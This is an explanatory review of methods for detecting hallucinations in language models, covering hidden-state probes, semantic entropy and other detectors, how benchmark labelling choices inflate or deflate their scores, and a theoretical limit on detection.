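Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, 2 and −1, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. Then w·h + b is 1.5 and p is 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the answer is wrong and 1.70 if it is right, so training on a right answer would adjust the weights to give similar states a lower p. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a hidden state typically has about 4,000 numbers. Some researchers replace logistic regression with a small neural network, which can also learn patterns that a weighted sum cannot express.

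The labels show which answers were wrong but not why, so the probe will use any feature that separates right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets most questions about capitals right and most questions about chemistry wrong, a probe that only detects chemistry will score well on new questions from the same mix, but it won't help decide which of two chemistry answers to trust. Testing the probe on unseen topics can expose this shortcut, while testing it on unseen questions from the same topics does not.

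### True and false sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced SAPLMA, a probe that later studies often use as a baseline. They expected hidden states to reflect whether a statement is true because this information helps a model predict the next words. For example, after the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to explain that this is an old misconception, whereas after the true version it may go on to discuss the other planets.

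A language model can still produce false statements because it commits to one token at a time. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is plausible, since Pluto was once classified as the smallest planet. GPT-4 completed "Pluto is the smallest" with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics. They took most of the sentences from tables, pairing, for example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" with a false version that gives 34. Two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, processed the sentences, and a network with three hidden layers classified each sentence as true or false from the hidden state of its final token. Each time, they trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

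The probe's average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, using the best of five layers for each model. For Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. Accuracy was only 54% when the researchers gave OPT a few labelled examples and asked it whether a sentence was true. When they shuffled the labels, the probe's accuracy on the training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, so it had found a real pattern in the hidden states, but this control doesn't show what the pattern is.

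The results were weaker on 245 sentences that OPT had generated. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and the probe classified about 70% of the sentences as true when just under half were. Raising the threshold for "true" to about 0.88 improved the best layer's accuracy to 71%. GPT-4 got 84% when asked about the same sentences. The generated sentences are the better test for hallucination detection because a model's own errors usually look plausible, and few models would generate a sentence saying that hydrogen has an atomic number of 34.

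### The tokens that carry the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that it matters a great deal which token a probe reads. Earlier probes mostly used the last token of the answer or of the question. But in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the actual answer is "Hartford", which comes several tokens before the end. The researchers therefore also probed these *exact answer tokens*. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets and let the models answer at any length.

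The table gives AUROC for detecting wrong answers on three of the datasets. The first figure in each cell is for Mistral 7B Instruct and the second for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Detector | TriviaQA (trivia) | Winobias (pronouns) | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| Model's judgment of its own answer | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.62 |
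| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71 / 0.81 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

The signal was already fairly strong at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. It weakened as the answer began and peaked at the exact answer tokens. Using these tokens in practice requires locating them first, which Orgad and colleagues did with another language model.

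Probes did much worse when Orgad and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another. Most still beat guessing, but on a generous measure that gave a probe credit for ranking answers in the wrong order as if the order had been right. The lowest token score, which needs no training, did about as well as these probes in most cases. Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as from one set of factual questions to another. The researchers conclude that models have several internal codes for truth, which depend on the skill involved, rather than a single one.

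They also sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to predict from a single answer how the model would behave across repeated samples. The probes detected questions to which the model gave more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions where it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67. Errors that a model repeats are therefore hard to detect from hidden states as well as from samples.

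### Predicting disagreement from one answer

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low, rather than whether an answer is right or wrong. For each training question, the method samples several answers, calculates their semantic entropy, and labels the question "high" or "low" according to a threshold. Logistic regression then learns to predict this label from the hidden state. Only training requires sampling, so a new question needs a single pass. One version uses the hidden state just before the answer begins, so it can flag a question before the model generates any of the answer.

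This approach doesn't require correct answers, so developers can train the probe on questions whose answers nobody has checked. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such probes also generalize better than probes trained on correctness. But a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample gets the label "low", so the probe learns to treat such cases as safe. The advantage in generalization is also in doubt, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that their adaptation of the method did little better than guessing on freely generated answers.

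### Invented names in long answers

One score for a whole answer is of limited use for a biography with thirty names and dates. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) designed a probe that scores every token as the model writes. The training texts have a label for each *entity*, such as a person or a place. An entity counts as hallucinated if the evidence does not support it or is insufficient, so the probe follows the broad definition of hallucination.

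Every token in a hallucinated entity gets the training label 1, and all other tokens get 0. The probe outputs a probability for each token, and an entity's score is the highest of its tokens' probabilities. If an invented name consists of four tokens that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, its score is 0.8. The average would be 0.43, which might be too low to flag the name. Using the highest probability helps because an invented name often starts with a common first name, which is weak evidence of fabrication by itself. However, longer names are more likely to get a high score by chance because they have more tokens.

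Focusing on entities makes immediate warnings possible. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an entity has clear boundaries, while a checker often has to wait for the end of the sentence to extract a claim. The drawback is that words outside entities are always labeled 0, even if they are false. In the summary that has revenue "exceeding the company's forecast", the error contains no entity, so the probe learns not to flag it.

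Obeso and colleagues also tried adding small trainable matrices to the model itself, a technique called LoRA. This lets the model adapt its hidden states to the detection task, but it could also change what the model writes, so training penalizes such changes. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* argues that linear probes can capture only shallow patterns and replaces them with a neural network. That may help, but Orgad and colleagues' best probes were linear too, and for Mistral, moving them to a better token raised their AUROC on the math problems from 0.74 to 0.92.

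### Checking the question before the answer

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that estimates, from the question alone, the probability that a model will answer correctly. A small transformer computes this probability from the hidden states of all the question's tokens at one intermediate layer. Because these states exist before the first word of the answer, the detector can run while the model starts writing. If the probability is low, the system can pass the question to a stronger model almost at once. A more accurate version also uses the tokens of the answer.

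The researchers had each model answer every question once and asked GPT-4o to compare the answer with the reference. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5 7B, the model on which the detector did best:

| Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| DRIFT, question only | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| DRIFT, question and answer | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

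Across three models and four datasets, the version of DRIFT that uses answers had the highest AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations, but its lead over HaloScope, an earlier detector based on hidden states, is less certain. Two of HaloScope's scores for Qwen match its scores for Gemma 3 4B to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The largest reported gain, 13 points on NQ-Open, is over the version of HaloScope that uses only the question. HaloScope scored 0.86 on that dataset when it used the answer, higher than DRIFT's 0.83 for the question alone.

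Bhatnagar and colleagues also report that on TriviaQA, accuracy rises from 85.7% to 95.6% if the system keeps only the 60% of questions with the highest confidence. But they list Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA as 56.7%, so it is unclear what the 85.7% refers to. The AUROC values do not depend on this figure and are better evidence that the detector works.

The best layer for the probe was near the middle or somewhat later: layer 20 of 28 for Qwen, 14 of 32 for Llama 2 7B and about 28 of 35 for Gemma. Bhatnagar and colleagues think the last layers discard information about confidence because choosing the next token doesn't require it. Azaria and Mitchell also got their best results for Llama 2 from the middle layer. But for OPT, the best layer moved from the 20th to the 28th when the model had generated the sentences itself, so the choice of layer needs to be tested on the kind of text the probe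 will be used for.

### Following a token through the layers

Most probes read a single layer. In *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead track how a token's hidden state changes from layer to layer as the model arrives at its next word. They aim to detect answers that are unfaithful to the supplied context.

The method first subtracts an offset that each layer adds to every token, which doesn't depend on the particular word. To find the directions that separate competing words, it then identifies the leading token and its closest competitors at each layer and calculates the differences between their vectors. The main directions among these differences form a small coordinate system for each group of neighbouring layers. Because these axes are arbitrary, the method rotates each system to match the previous one before comparing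 positions.

The method then measures how far the state moves at each layer, how sharply it turns, and how much the coordinate system changes. Suppose a state has the coordinates (3, 4) after one layer and (0, 5) after the next, with no rotation needed. The step length is the square root of 3² + 1², or about 3.2, and the turning angle is about 37 degrees. A small recurrent network learns from labelled examples which sequences of measurements tend to accompany hallucinations. Jeong and colleagues report that it consistently separates hallucinated from sound outputs across tasks and models.

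The measurements also identify the token and layer where the path became abnormal. The system can return to that token, shorten the oversized step at that layer without changing the rest of the hidden state, and let the model continue from there. Jeong and colleagues report that this reduces hallucination, which would be stronger evidence than detection alone that the abnormal step contributed to the error. But if the model samples its tokens, a second attempt may be better by chance, so a fair test compares the correction with regenerating from the same token without it.

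### Two detectors called DRIFT

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's PARALLAX study of May 2026 includes a detector called DRIFT, which is unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' January detector of the same name. The PARALLAX version subtracts the hidden states of four upper layers from one another in all six possible pairs and gives the differences to a logistic probe, so it measures change between layers. The January detector doesn't measure this change because it uses a single layer, even though its name stands for "Detecting Representational Inconsistencies for Factual Truthfulness".

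*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) also uses "drift" for changes between layers. In one example, the context makes clear that "bank" means a riverbank. In the early layers of a very small Qwen model, the words closest to the hidden state relate to rivers, but in later layers they relate to finance, and the model gives the wrong answer. This happens while the model computes one token. None of these methods measures whether a long conversation is moving away from its purpose.

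### Does the model know it is wrong?

The title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper states that the model's internal state "knows", although the text more cautiously puts the word in quotation marks. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* takes the success of probes as a sign that models "inherently possess self-knowledge". Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, had found that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ between genuine and fabricated answers. But a probe shows only that someone can extract the information. A chest X-ray also contains information about pneumonia without knowing anything about it. A probe might also be detecting something that only correlates with error, such as wording, topic or the difficulty of the question.

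Wording does not explain SAPLMA's results on new topics. Azaria and Mitchell trained the same classifier on BERT, an older language model whose vectors also reflect how a sentence is worded, and got only 54%. On some other datasets, wording explains almost all of the results because the prompts contain the correct and the hallucinated answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got an AUROC of 0.98 on one of these by comparing the texts alone. Familiar phrasing also affects SAPLMA. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" a 99% probability of being true, but gave only 5% to "Kevin Durant is a basketeer", which means the same thing but uses a rare word.

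The evidence that topic matters is stronger. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, trained probes on general questions and tested them on biomedical ones. They also built a probe that removes the part of the answer's hidden state that points in the same direction as the question's:

v = h_A − ((h_A·h_Q) ÷ (h_Q·h_Q)) × h_Q

where h_A is the hidden state at the end of the answer and h_Q the one at the end of the question. If h_Q were (1, 0) and h_A were (3, 2), v would be (0, 2). The table gives the range of AUROC values on the biomedical questions for four models with 2 to 30 billion parameters:

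| Probe | Trained with biomedical questions | Trained on general questions only |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.76–0.83 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Question's direction removed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.72–0.78 |
| Question's direction removed, question's own state added | 0.81–0.86 | 0.65–0.74 |

SAPLMA was barely better than guessing for most of the models when the topic changed. Its comparison with the new probes is imperfect because they also select their layers and dimensions differently. The last two rows give a clearer comparison because they differ mainly in whether the probe uses the question's hidden state. Using it improved results when the training questions were biomedical and worsened them on all four models when they were not. This is consistent with probes partly learning which topics a model gets wrong.

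The signal also partly reflects how difficult the question is. Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector did nearly as well with the question alone as it did with the answer, and a detector given only the question cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Testing whether hidden states also reflect the answer itself requires comparing different answers to the same question, which keeps topic and difficulty constant. Orgad and colleagues did this with their 30 samples and used the probe to choose the answer most likely to be correct.

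Using the probe to choose answers raised accuracy on all three tasks examined. The gains reached 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including those where the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally got it right. Some of that gain is automatic if the baseline is the model's most common answer, since that answer is wrong for every question in such a group. But accuracy also rose over all questions together, so difficulty and topic cannot be the whole explanation. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still regularly generate a wrong one, perhaps because training rewards likely text rather than true text.

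This experiment does not rule out another explanation. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether its answer is true. The study divides false answers into two groups. *Unassociated hallucinations* are answers that the model has not learned to connect strongly with the subject, such as a guessed birthday for an unknown chemist. *Associated hallucinations* follow a strong but misleading connection that the model has learned. For example, a model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada because the two words often occur together.

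The hidden states for associated hallucinations overlapped with those for correct answers, and detectors had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these hallucinations for LLaMA. If hidden states encoded truth itself, both groups of hallucinations should have been detectable. The recall explanation also accounts for the basketeer and the poor results on repeated errors, and it fits the evidence better than the claim that models know when they are wrong. Recall is still a useful signal, since most of what a model has learned well is true, but it fails on widespread misconceptions, where a warning would be particularly valuable.

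A hidden state may contain a detectable signal that the model doesn't use. Testing whether the model uses it requires changing the hidden state and observing whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues did this for name recognition in their steering experiments. The results are good evidence that models use a signal of familiarity, but not that models use a signal of truth.

### Correctness as a stand-in for hallucination

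Most of these studies label wrong answers as hallucinations. Orgad and colleagues do so explicitly, counting biased answers and failures of reasoning as well as false facts. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, their method detects uncertainty, so it can find errors due to missing knowledge but not those due to false training data or faulty logic. They regard their scores as a lower bound because the tests include all three kinds of error.

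"Cannot" seems too strong, however, because what a probe can detect depends on its training examples as well as on the model's uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues' probes, when trained on math problems, detected wrong answers to such problems with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.95. Tan and colleagues' probes caught many errors that a model repeated every time.

Correctness labels also misclassify some sound answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues told GPT-4o to accept an answer only if it added no "incorrect, conflicting, or extra information". A judge following this rule strictly would reject an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but adds that the city lies on the Seine. A lucky guess at a birthday counts as correct, so the probe is trained to treat it like a fact the model had learned. Orgad and colleagues excluded refusals, so their figures do not show how a probe would handle an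 honest "I don't know".

### Access to the weights

A probe requires the model's hidden states, which outsiders can compute only if the developer has released the weights. Developers could run probes on their own closed models, but their customers would have to probe a second, open model, as in Tan and colleagues' cross-model method. Such a probe measures the open model's uncertainty about the answer, and the open model may lack knowledge that the closed one has. Each model also needs its own probe, because a given position in the hidden states doesn't represent the same thing in different models.

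The need for access also limits the evidence, since most of the models in these studies have between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their detector to work better on frontier models because its results improved with size. But from 7 to 32 billion parameters, AUROC rose on only one of their two datasets and stayed about the same on the other. Their other measure, the average accuracy on the answers the system keeps, improved on both, but it would also rise if a larger model answered more questions correctly, even if the detector did not improve.

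## How well detectors do in controlled tests

Most of the scores so far come from the researchers who designed the detectors, and each group chose its own models, questions and labels. Three later studies compared many detectors under common conditions. With better labels, some detectors lost most of their advantage over guessing. On the RAGTruth documents, the same probe scored 0.46 in one study and up to 0.78 in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who wrote the answers and how the researchers labelled them.

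### Labels from word overlap

Researchers test a detector by labeling a set of answers as sound or hallucinated and measuring how well the detector's scores separate the two groups. The answers come from the model under test or from an existing collection.

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many studies of question answering use a program to compare each answer with a reference answer. A common choice is ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. Studies commonly label an answer as hallucinated if their harmonic mean (F1) is below 0.3.

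*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how scoring by word overlap can mislabel answers. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the answer is "23 episodes" and the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

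If the reference answer is a single word and the model's answer contains it, F1 is 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of words in the model's answer. A correct answer then passes only if it has at most five words, so the label depends on the answer's length as well as its correctness.

### A judge instead of ROUGE

*The Illusion of Progress* replaced ROUGE with a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, which is given the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and labels the model's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". To check the judge, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to questions from NQ-Open. The judge and ROUGE each caught 95.7% of the answers that the labellers considered wrong, but the labellers agreed with 73.6% of the judge's flags and only 40.1% of ROUGE's.

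The researchers chose these 200 answers to study cases where the two methods conflicted, not at random, so the precision figures don't show how either method would do on ordinary answers. The methods must have agreed on some of the 200, because otherwise only one of them would have caught each wrong answer. The judge clearly did better than ROUGE here, but about a quarter of its flags were mistaken.

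In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct answered 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 4,150 from SQuAD without the passages, and 3,842 from TriviaQA. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible". The table shows each detector's AUROC, first with ROUGE labels and then with the judge's labels. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet all measure how widely hidden states spread out, EigenScore across repeated answers and the other two within one answer. The detector in the last row scores an answer only by its length.

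| Detector | Llama, NQ-Open | Llama, SQuAD | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, NQ-Open | Mistral, SQuAD | Mistral, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 → 0.700 | 0.703 → 0.687 | 0.733 → 0.789 | 0.852 → 0.584 | 0.516 → 0.500 | 0.843 → 0.627 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.521 → 0.605 | 0.558 → 0.611 | 0.563 → 0.636 | 0.718 → 0.645 | 0.734 → 0.657 | 0.586 → 0.596 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 → 0.742 | 0.707 → 0.705 | 0.769 → 0.832 | 0.836 → 0.729 | 0.784 → 0.701 | 0.726 → 0.707 |
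| EigenScore | 0.816 → 0.686 | 0.720 → 0.638 | 0.752 → 0.734 | 0.873 → 0.669 | 0.803 → 0.648 | 0.775 → 0.652 |
| eRank | 0.825 → 0.632 | 0.754 → 0.621 | 0.717 → 0.660 | 0.925 → 0.678 | 0.518 → 0.511 | 0.851 → 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.511 → 0.515 | 0.521 → 0.536 | 0.604 → 0.509 | 0.628 → 0.508 | 0.562 → 0.518 | 0.843 → 0.606 |
| Answer length | 0.834 → 0.616 | 0.777 → 0.622 | 0.760 → 0.691 | 0.934 → 0.634 | 0.860 → 0.624 | 0.929 → 0.673 |

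Among established detectors, perplexity drops the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference of 0.268 by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of about 31%. Because guessing already gets 0.5, it is fairer to say that perplexity's lead over guessing shrank from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

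Mistral often gave long answers despite the request to be brief, which explains much of the difference. ROUGE counted only 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge. ROUGE distorts the results less when the answers have the same form as the references. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, the ROUGE and judge labels agreed much better for Llama. Its measured accuracy on NQ-Open was then 28.1% with ROUGE and 29.2% with the judge, and perplexity's average AUROC was 0.78 with either set of labels.

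Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, kept its performance best when the judge's labels replaced those based on ROUGE. Its average score rose slightly for Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760, and fell for Mistral, from 0.782 to 0.712. It scored highest in all six columns with the judge's labels, but in only one with the ROUGE labels.

### Answer length and refusals

With ROUGE labels, answer length beat every detector in five of the six columns. This result reflects the labels more than hallucination, since ROUGE penalizes long answers and so makes length look like a sign of error. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers confirmed this. After four repetitions, the AUROC on NQ-Open had risen from 0.852 to 0.964, although the answers contained no new claims.

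Some of the effect remains with better labels, because wrong answers did tend to be longer. With the example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. The abstract's suggestion that length can rival complex detectors is fair, but length did not beat semantic entropy on average for either model. EigenScore looks weaker by comparison, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. It may largely be a computationally heavy way to measure length.

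The researchers also counted refusals as hallucinations. This matters most for Llama on SQuAD with example answers, where the model declined 924 of 4,150 questions. The judge marked about 82% of all its answers there as wrong, so refusals made up more than a quarter of the supposed hallucinations. Most definitions would not count "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination, and a phrase search could easily find it. Refusals are also usually full sentences, whereas the other answers often have only a few words, so refusals may explain part of the length baseline's success, but the results do not separate them from other wrong answers.

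### Six corpora and a text-only baseline

In the PARALLAX study of May 2026, Hussain and Kantarcioglu focused more on where the answers come from. They evaluated 22 detection methods using 12 open models and six corpora, but ran all 22 methods only on Llama 3.3 70B. For the other 11 models, they tested a few methods on two of the corpora.

The paper describes four of the corpora as *teacher-forced*, meaning that the prompt contains both the correct and the false answer. It describes the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as *live generation*, meaning that the model responds freely and someone labels the response afterwards.

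The study's control is a text-only baseline. It turns each answer into word counts, gives rare words more weight, and calculates the cosine similarity between the answer and the reference answer. Scores range from 0 for no words in common to 1 for the same words. "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70" would score 2/3 if every word had the same weight. The table shows AUROC values for Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT is the study's own probe, which uses differences between upper layers, and SAPLMA is the older probe that reads a statement's final token.

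| Corpus | Text only | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Legal (court cases) | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth (answers from documents) | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench (several subjects) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

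Comparing words was enough to separate nearly all false answers from correct ones on HaluEval, so DRIFT's AUROC of 0.96 is not evidence that it detects anything about the model's knowledge. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the HaluEval questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell to 0.62.

However, the text baseline uses the answer key, which isn't available to detectors in ordinary use. Its score of 0.98 shows that the wording differs, but it doesn't show that a probe detects the difference. On the legal questions, the baseline scored 0.89 while both probes scored close to chance, and SAPLMA failed on HaluEval too. Most of the 22 methods were near chance on HaluEval, so its flaw didn't raise their scores. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that such flaws explain much of the field's reported progress. That conclusion is too broad, because many of the best-known results,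 including those for semantic entropy, come from answers that the tested models wrote themselves.

### The corpus or its use?

In the main test in *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a model saw one answer to each question, picked at random from a correct and a false one, and had to judge whether that answer contained hallucinated information. ChatGPT was right 62.6% of the time on the question-answering part. In a separate experiment, ChatGPT was also given the correct answer for comparison, and its accuracy dropped to 49.2%. The prompts with both answers that Hussain and Kantarcioglu criticize therefore reflect how later researchers used the corpus, and showing a model both answers doesn't automatically raise its accuracy.

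But HaluEval has its own weakness, because its correct answers came from existing datasets while ChatGPT wrote the false ones. ChatGPT was told to make them plausible and at most about five words longer than the correct answers, and it then chose the more convincing of two attempts. A classifier trained on both groups can learn to recognize ChatGPT's style or its slightly longer answers, even if the prompt is corrected and the classifier sees only one answer at a time.

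Answers that a model invents on request may also differ from the errors it makes when it tries to answer correctly. When asked to invent an answer, the model is given the right one and avoids it, whereas a model that errs while trying to be correct usually lacks the answer, and its probabilities and hidden states may differ considerably.

### Who wrote the answers

The same problem affects the two corpora that PARALLAX treats as live generation. RAGTruth's responses came from six 2023 models, not from Llama 3.3. HaluBench dates from 2024, so it cannot contain answers from Qwen3, one of the 12 models tested, which came out later. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also give only one set of counts for each corpus, such as 250 hallucinated and 250 sound answers for HaluBench. If every model had written its own answers, the counts would almost certainly differ between models.

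The probes therefore read the hidden states of one model while it processed text written by another. These states can show whether a claim is unfamiliar to the first model or conflicts with the document, but not whether the second model was guessing when it wrote the claim.

This could help explain why Hussain and Kantarcioglu report scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for all methods on RAGTruth. They suggest that internal states carry little signal once the prompt no longer contains the answer, but other causes are at least as likely. A RAGTruth response can be long and contain only one unsupported phrase, and DRIFT dilutes the evidence by averaging the hidden states of all the response's tokens. DRIFT also learned weights for 49,164 numbers from only about 400 training examples. LettuceDetect, which scores individual tokens and was trained on about 15,000 responses, shows that the hallucinations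 in this corpus are detectable.

The test set was also small. Holding out 20% of 500 responses leaves about 31 of one kind and 69 of the other, so few that guessing would score between 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests. The full results contradict the stated range. PRISM, another supervised probe, scored 0.39, and a method that measures how much hidden states vary across ten answers scored 0.78, well above the range for guessing. The paper does not reconcile the 0.78 score with its claim that no method exceeded chance.

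On HaluBench, the probes DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored 0.91 for Llama 3.3 70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to a real signal in the upper layers that a probe can learn to find from labelled examples. The result holds across models, with each probe averaging 0.88. This consistency is a little suspicious, because Gemma 3 4B scored 0.90 with DRIFT despite having far fewer parameters than Llama 3.3 70B and presumably knowing much less. If all the models read the same fixed answers, the probes may mostly be detecting properties of the text.

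The text baseline's score of 0.77 on HaluBench supports this reading, although a diagram in the paper puts it at about 0.50. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval also scored higher on HaluBench (0.73) than on any other corpus it had not been trained on. The probes beat the text baseline, which suggests that they capture more than simple word overlap, but a fair control would be a classifier trained on the answers' text with the same labels. The reported 95% interval for DRIFT, 0.889 to 0.938, is about as narrow as 500 test answers would give. With 100, it should be closer to 0.86 to 0.97.

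### When the models write their own answers

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, had the tested models write every answer. They compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the researchers excluded abstentions. The table compares their AUROC values on RAGTruth with those from PARALLAX:

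| Detector | PARALLAX (Llama 3.3 70B, existing answers) | OpenHalDet (four models, their own answers) |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.46 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MIND (a probe that needs no human labels) | 0.51 | 0.63–0.84 |
| PRISM | 0.39 | 0.60–0.80 |
| HaloScope | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment classifier | 0.54 | 0.61–0.71 |
| Token probabilities | 0.52 | 0.62–0.74 |

All six did better when the models wrote the answers. The studies also differ in their models, labels and implementations, so the comparison doesn't prove that authorship is the cause. But it is strong evidence that detectors based on hidden states can do better than they do on RAGTruth.

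The probes did not do well on every task. SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93 on tool calls by agents but only 0.57 to 0.67 on news summaries. MIND and SAPLMA were usually among the best detectors, but other methods with the same access to hidden states were close to guessing, so access helps only if the method uses it well. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, text-only, probability-based and hidden-state detectors each averaged about 66%.

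Even the ranking of familiar methods changed. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering, below perplexity's 0.67 to 0.76. In *The Illusion of Progress*, it had scored highest in every column when the judge labelled the answers. Li, Fang and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, excluded refusals, and included multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage. Any of these differences could have contributed, and a user cannot safely choose a detector from a single published ranking.

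### How many flags are right

AUROC also doesn't account for how common hallucinations are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are fabricated, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the sound answers. It flags 40 fabricated answers and 190 sound ones, so only 17% of its flags are correct. If its scores for fabricated and sound answers followed two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.88, higher than most of those above.

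The same detector looks much better on a test set where half the answers are hallucinated:

| Fabricated answers per 1,000 | Flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 195 | 317 | 156 | 49% |
| 50 | 230 | 40 | 17% |

The figure in the middle row comes from Li, Cheng and colleagues, whose annotators found hallucinations in 19.5% of 5,000 ChatGPT responses. The researchers had selected the requests to which ChatGPT gave the most varied responses, so the rate for ordinary requests was probably lower.

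If 5% of answers are fabricated and the detector catches 80% of them, it can flag only about 4% of the sound answers if half its flags are to be right. Whether 17% of flags being right is good enough depends on what the system does with a flagged answer. If it runs a web search to check each one, it checks 230 answers instead of 1,000, including 40 of the 50 fabrications. If it blocks them, users lose 190 sound answers along with the 40 fabricated ones, and they still see the other ten fabrications.

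### A theoretical limit

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked whether a detector could succeed even with unlimited data and computing power. They represent the world as the set K of all true statements, and the language model as the set G of all statements it can produce. The model hallucinates if any statement in G is not in K. The detector is given a list of candidates for K, which may be infinite. The correct one is on the list but is not identified.

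The detector sees true statements one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any candidate world. After each true statement it sees, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detecting hallucinations from examples of true statements is possible exactly when a learner could use the same examples to identify the real world among a set of candidates. A learner that has identified the real world can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can use it to identify the real world. The learner discards every candidate that lacks one of the true statements seen so far, then runs the detector on each remaining candidate as if it were a language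 model. The detector will eventually flag any candidate that contains every true statement plus some false ones, so the first candidate to pass both checks will eventually be the real world.

For most collections of candidate worlds, it is impossible to learn which one is real from true statements alone. For example, suppose every statement has the form "n is on the list", and the list either contains all whole numbers or stops somewhere. A model that can produce this statement for every n hallucinates if and only if the list stops.

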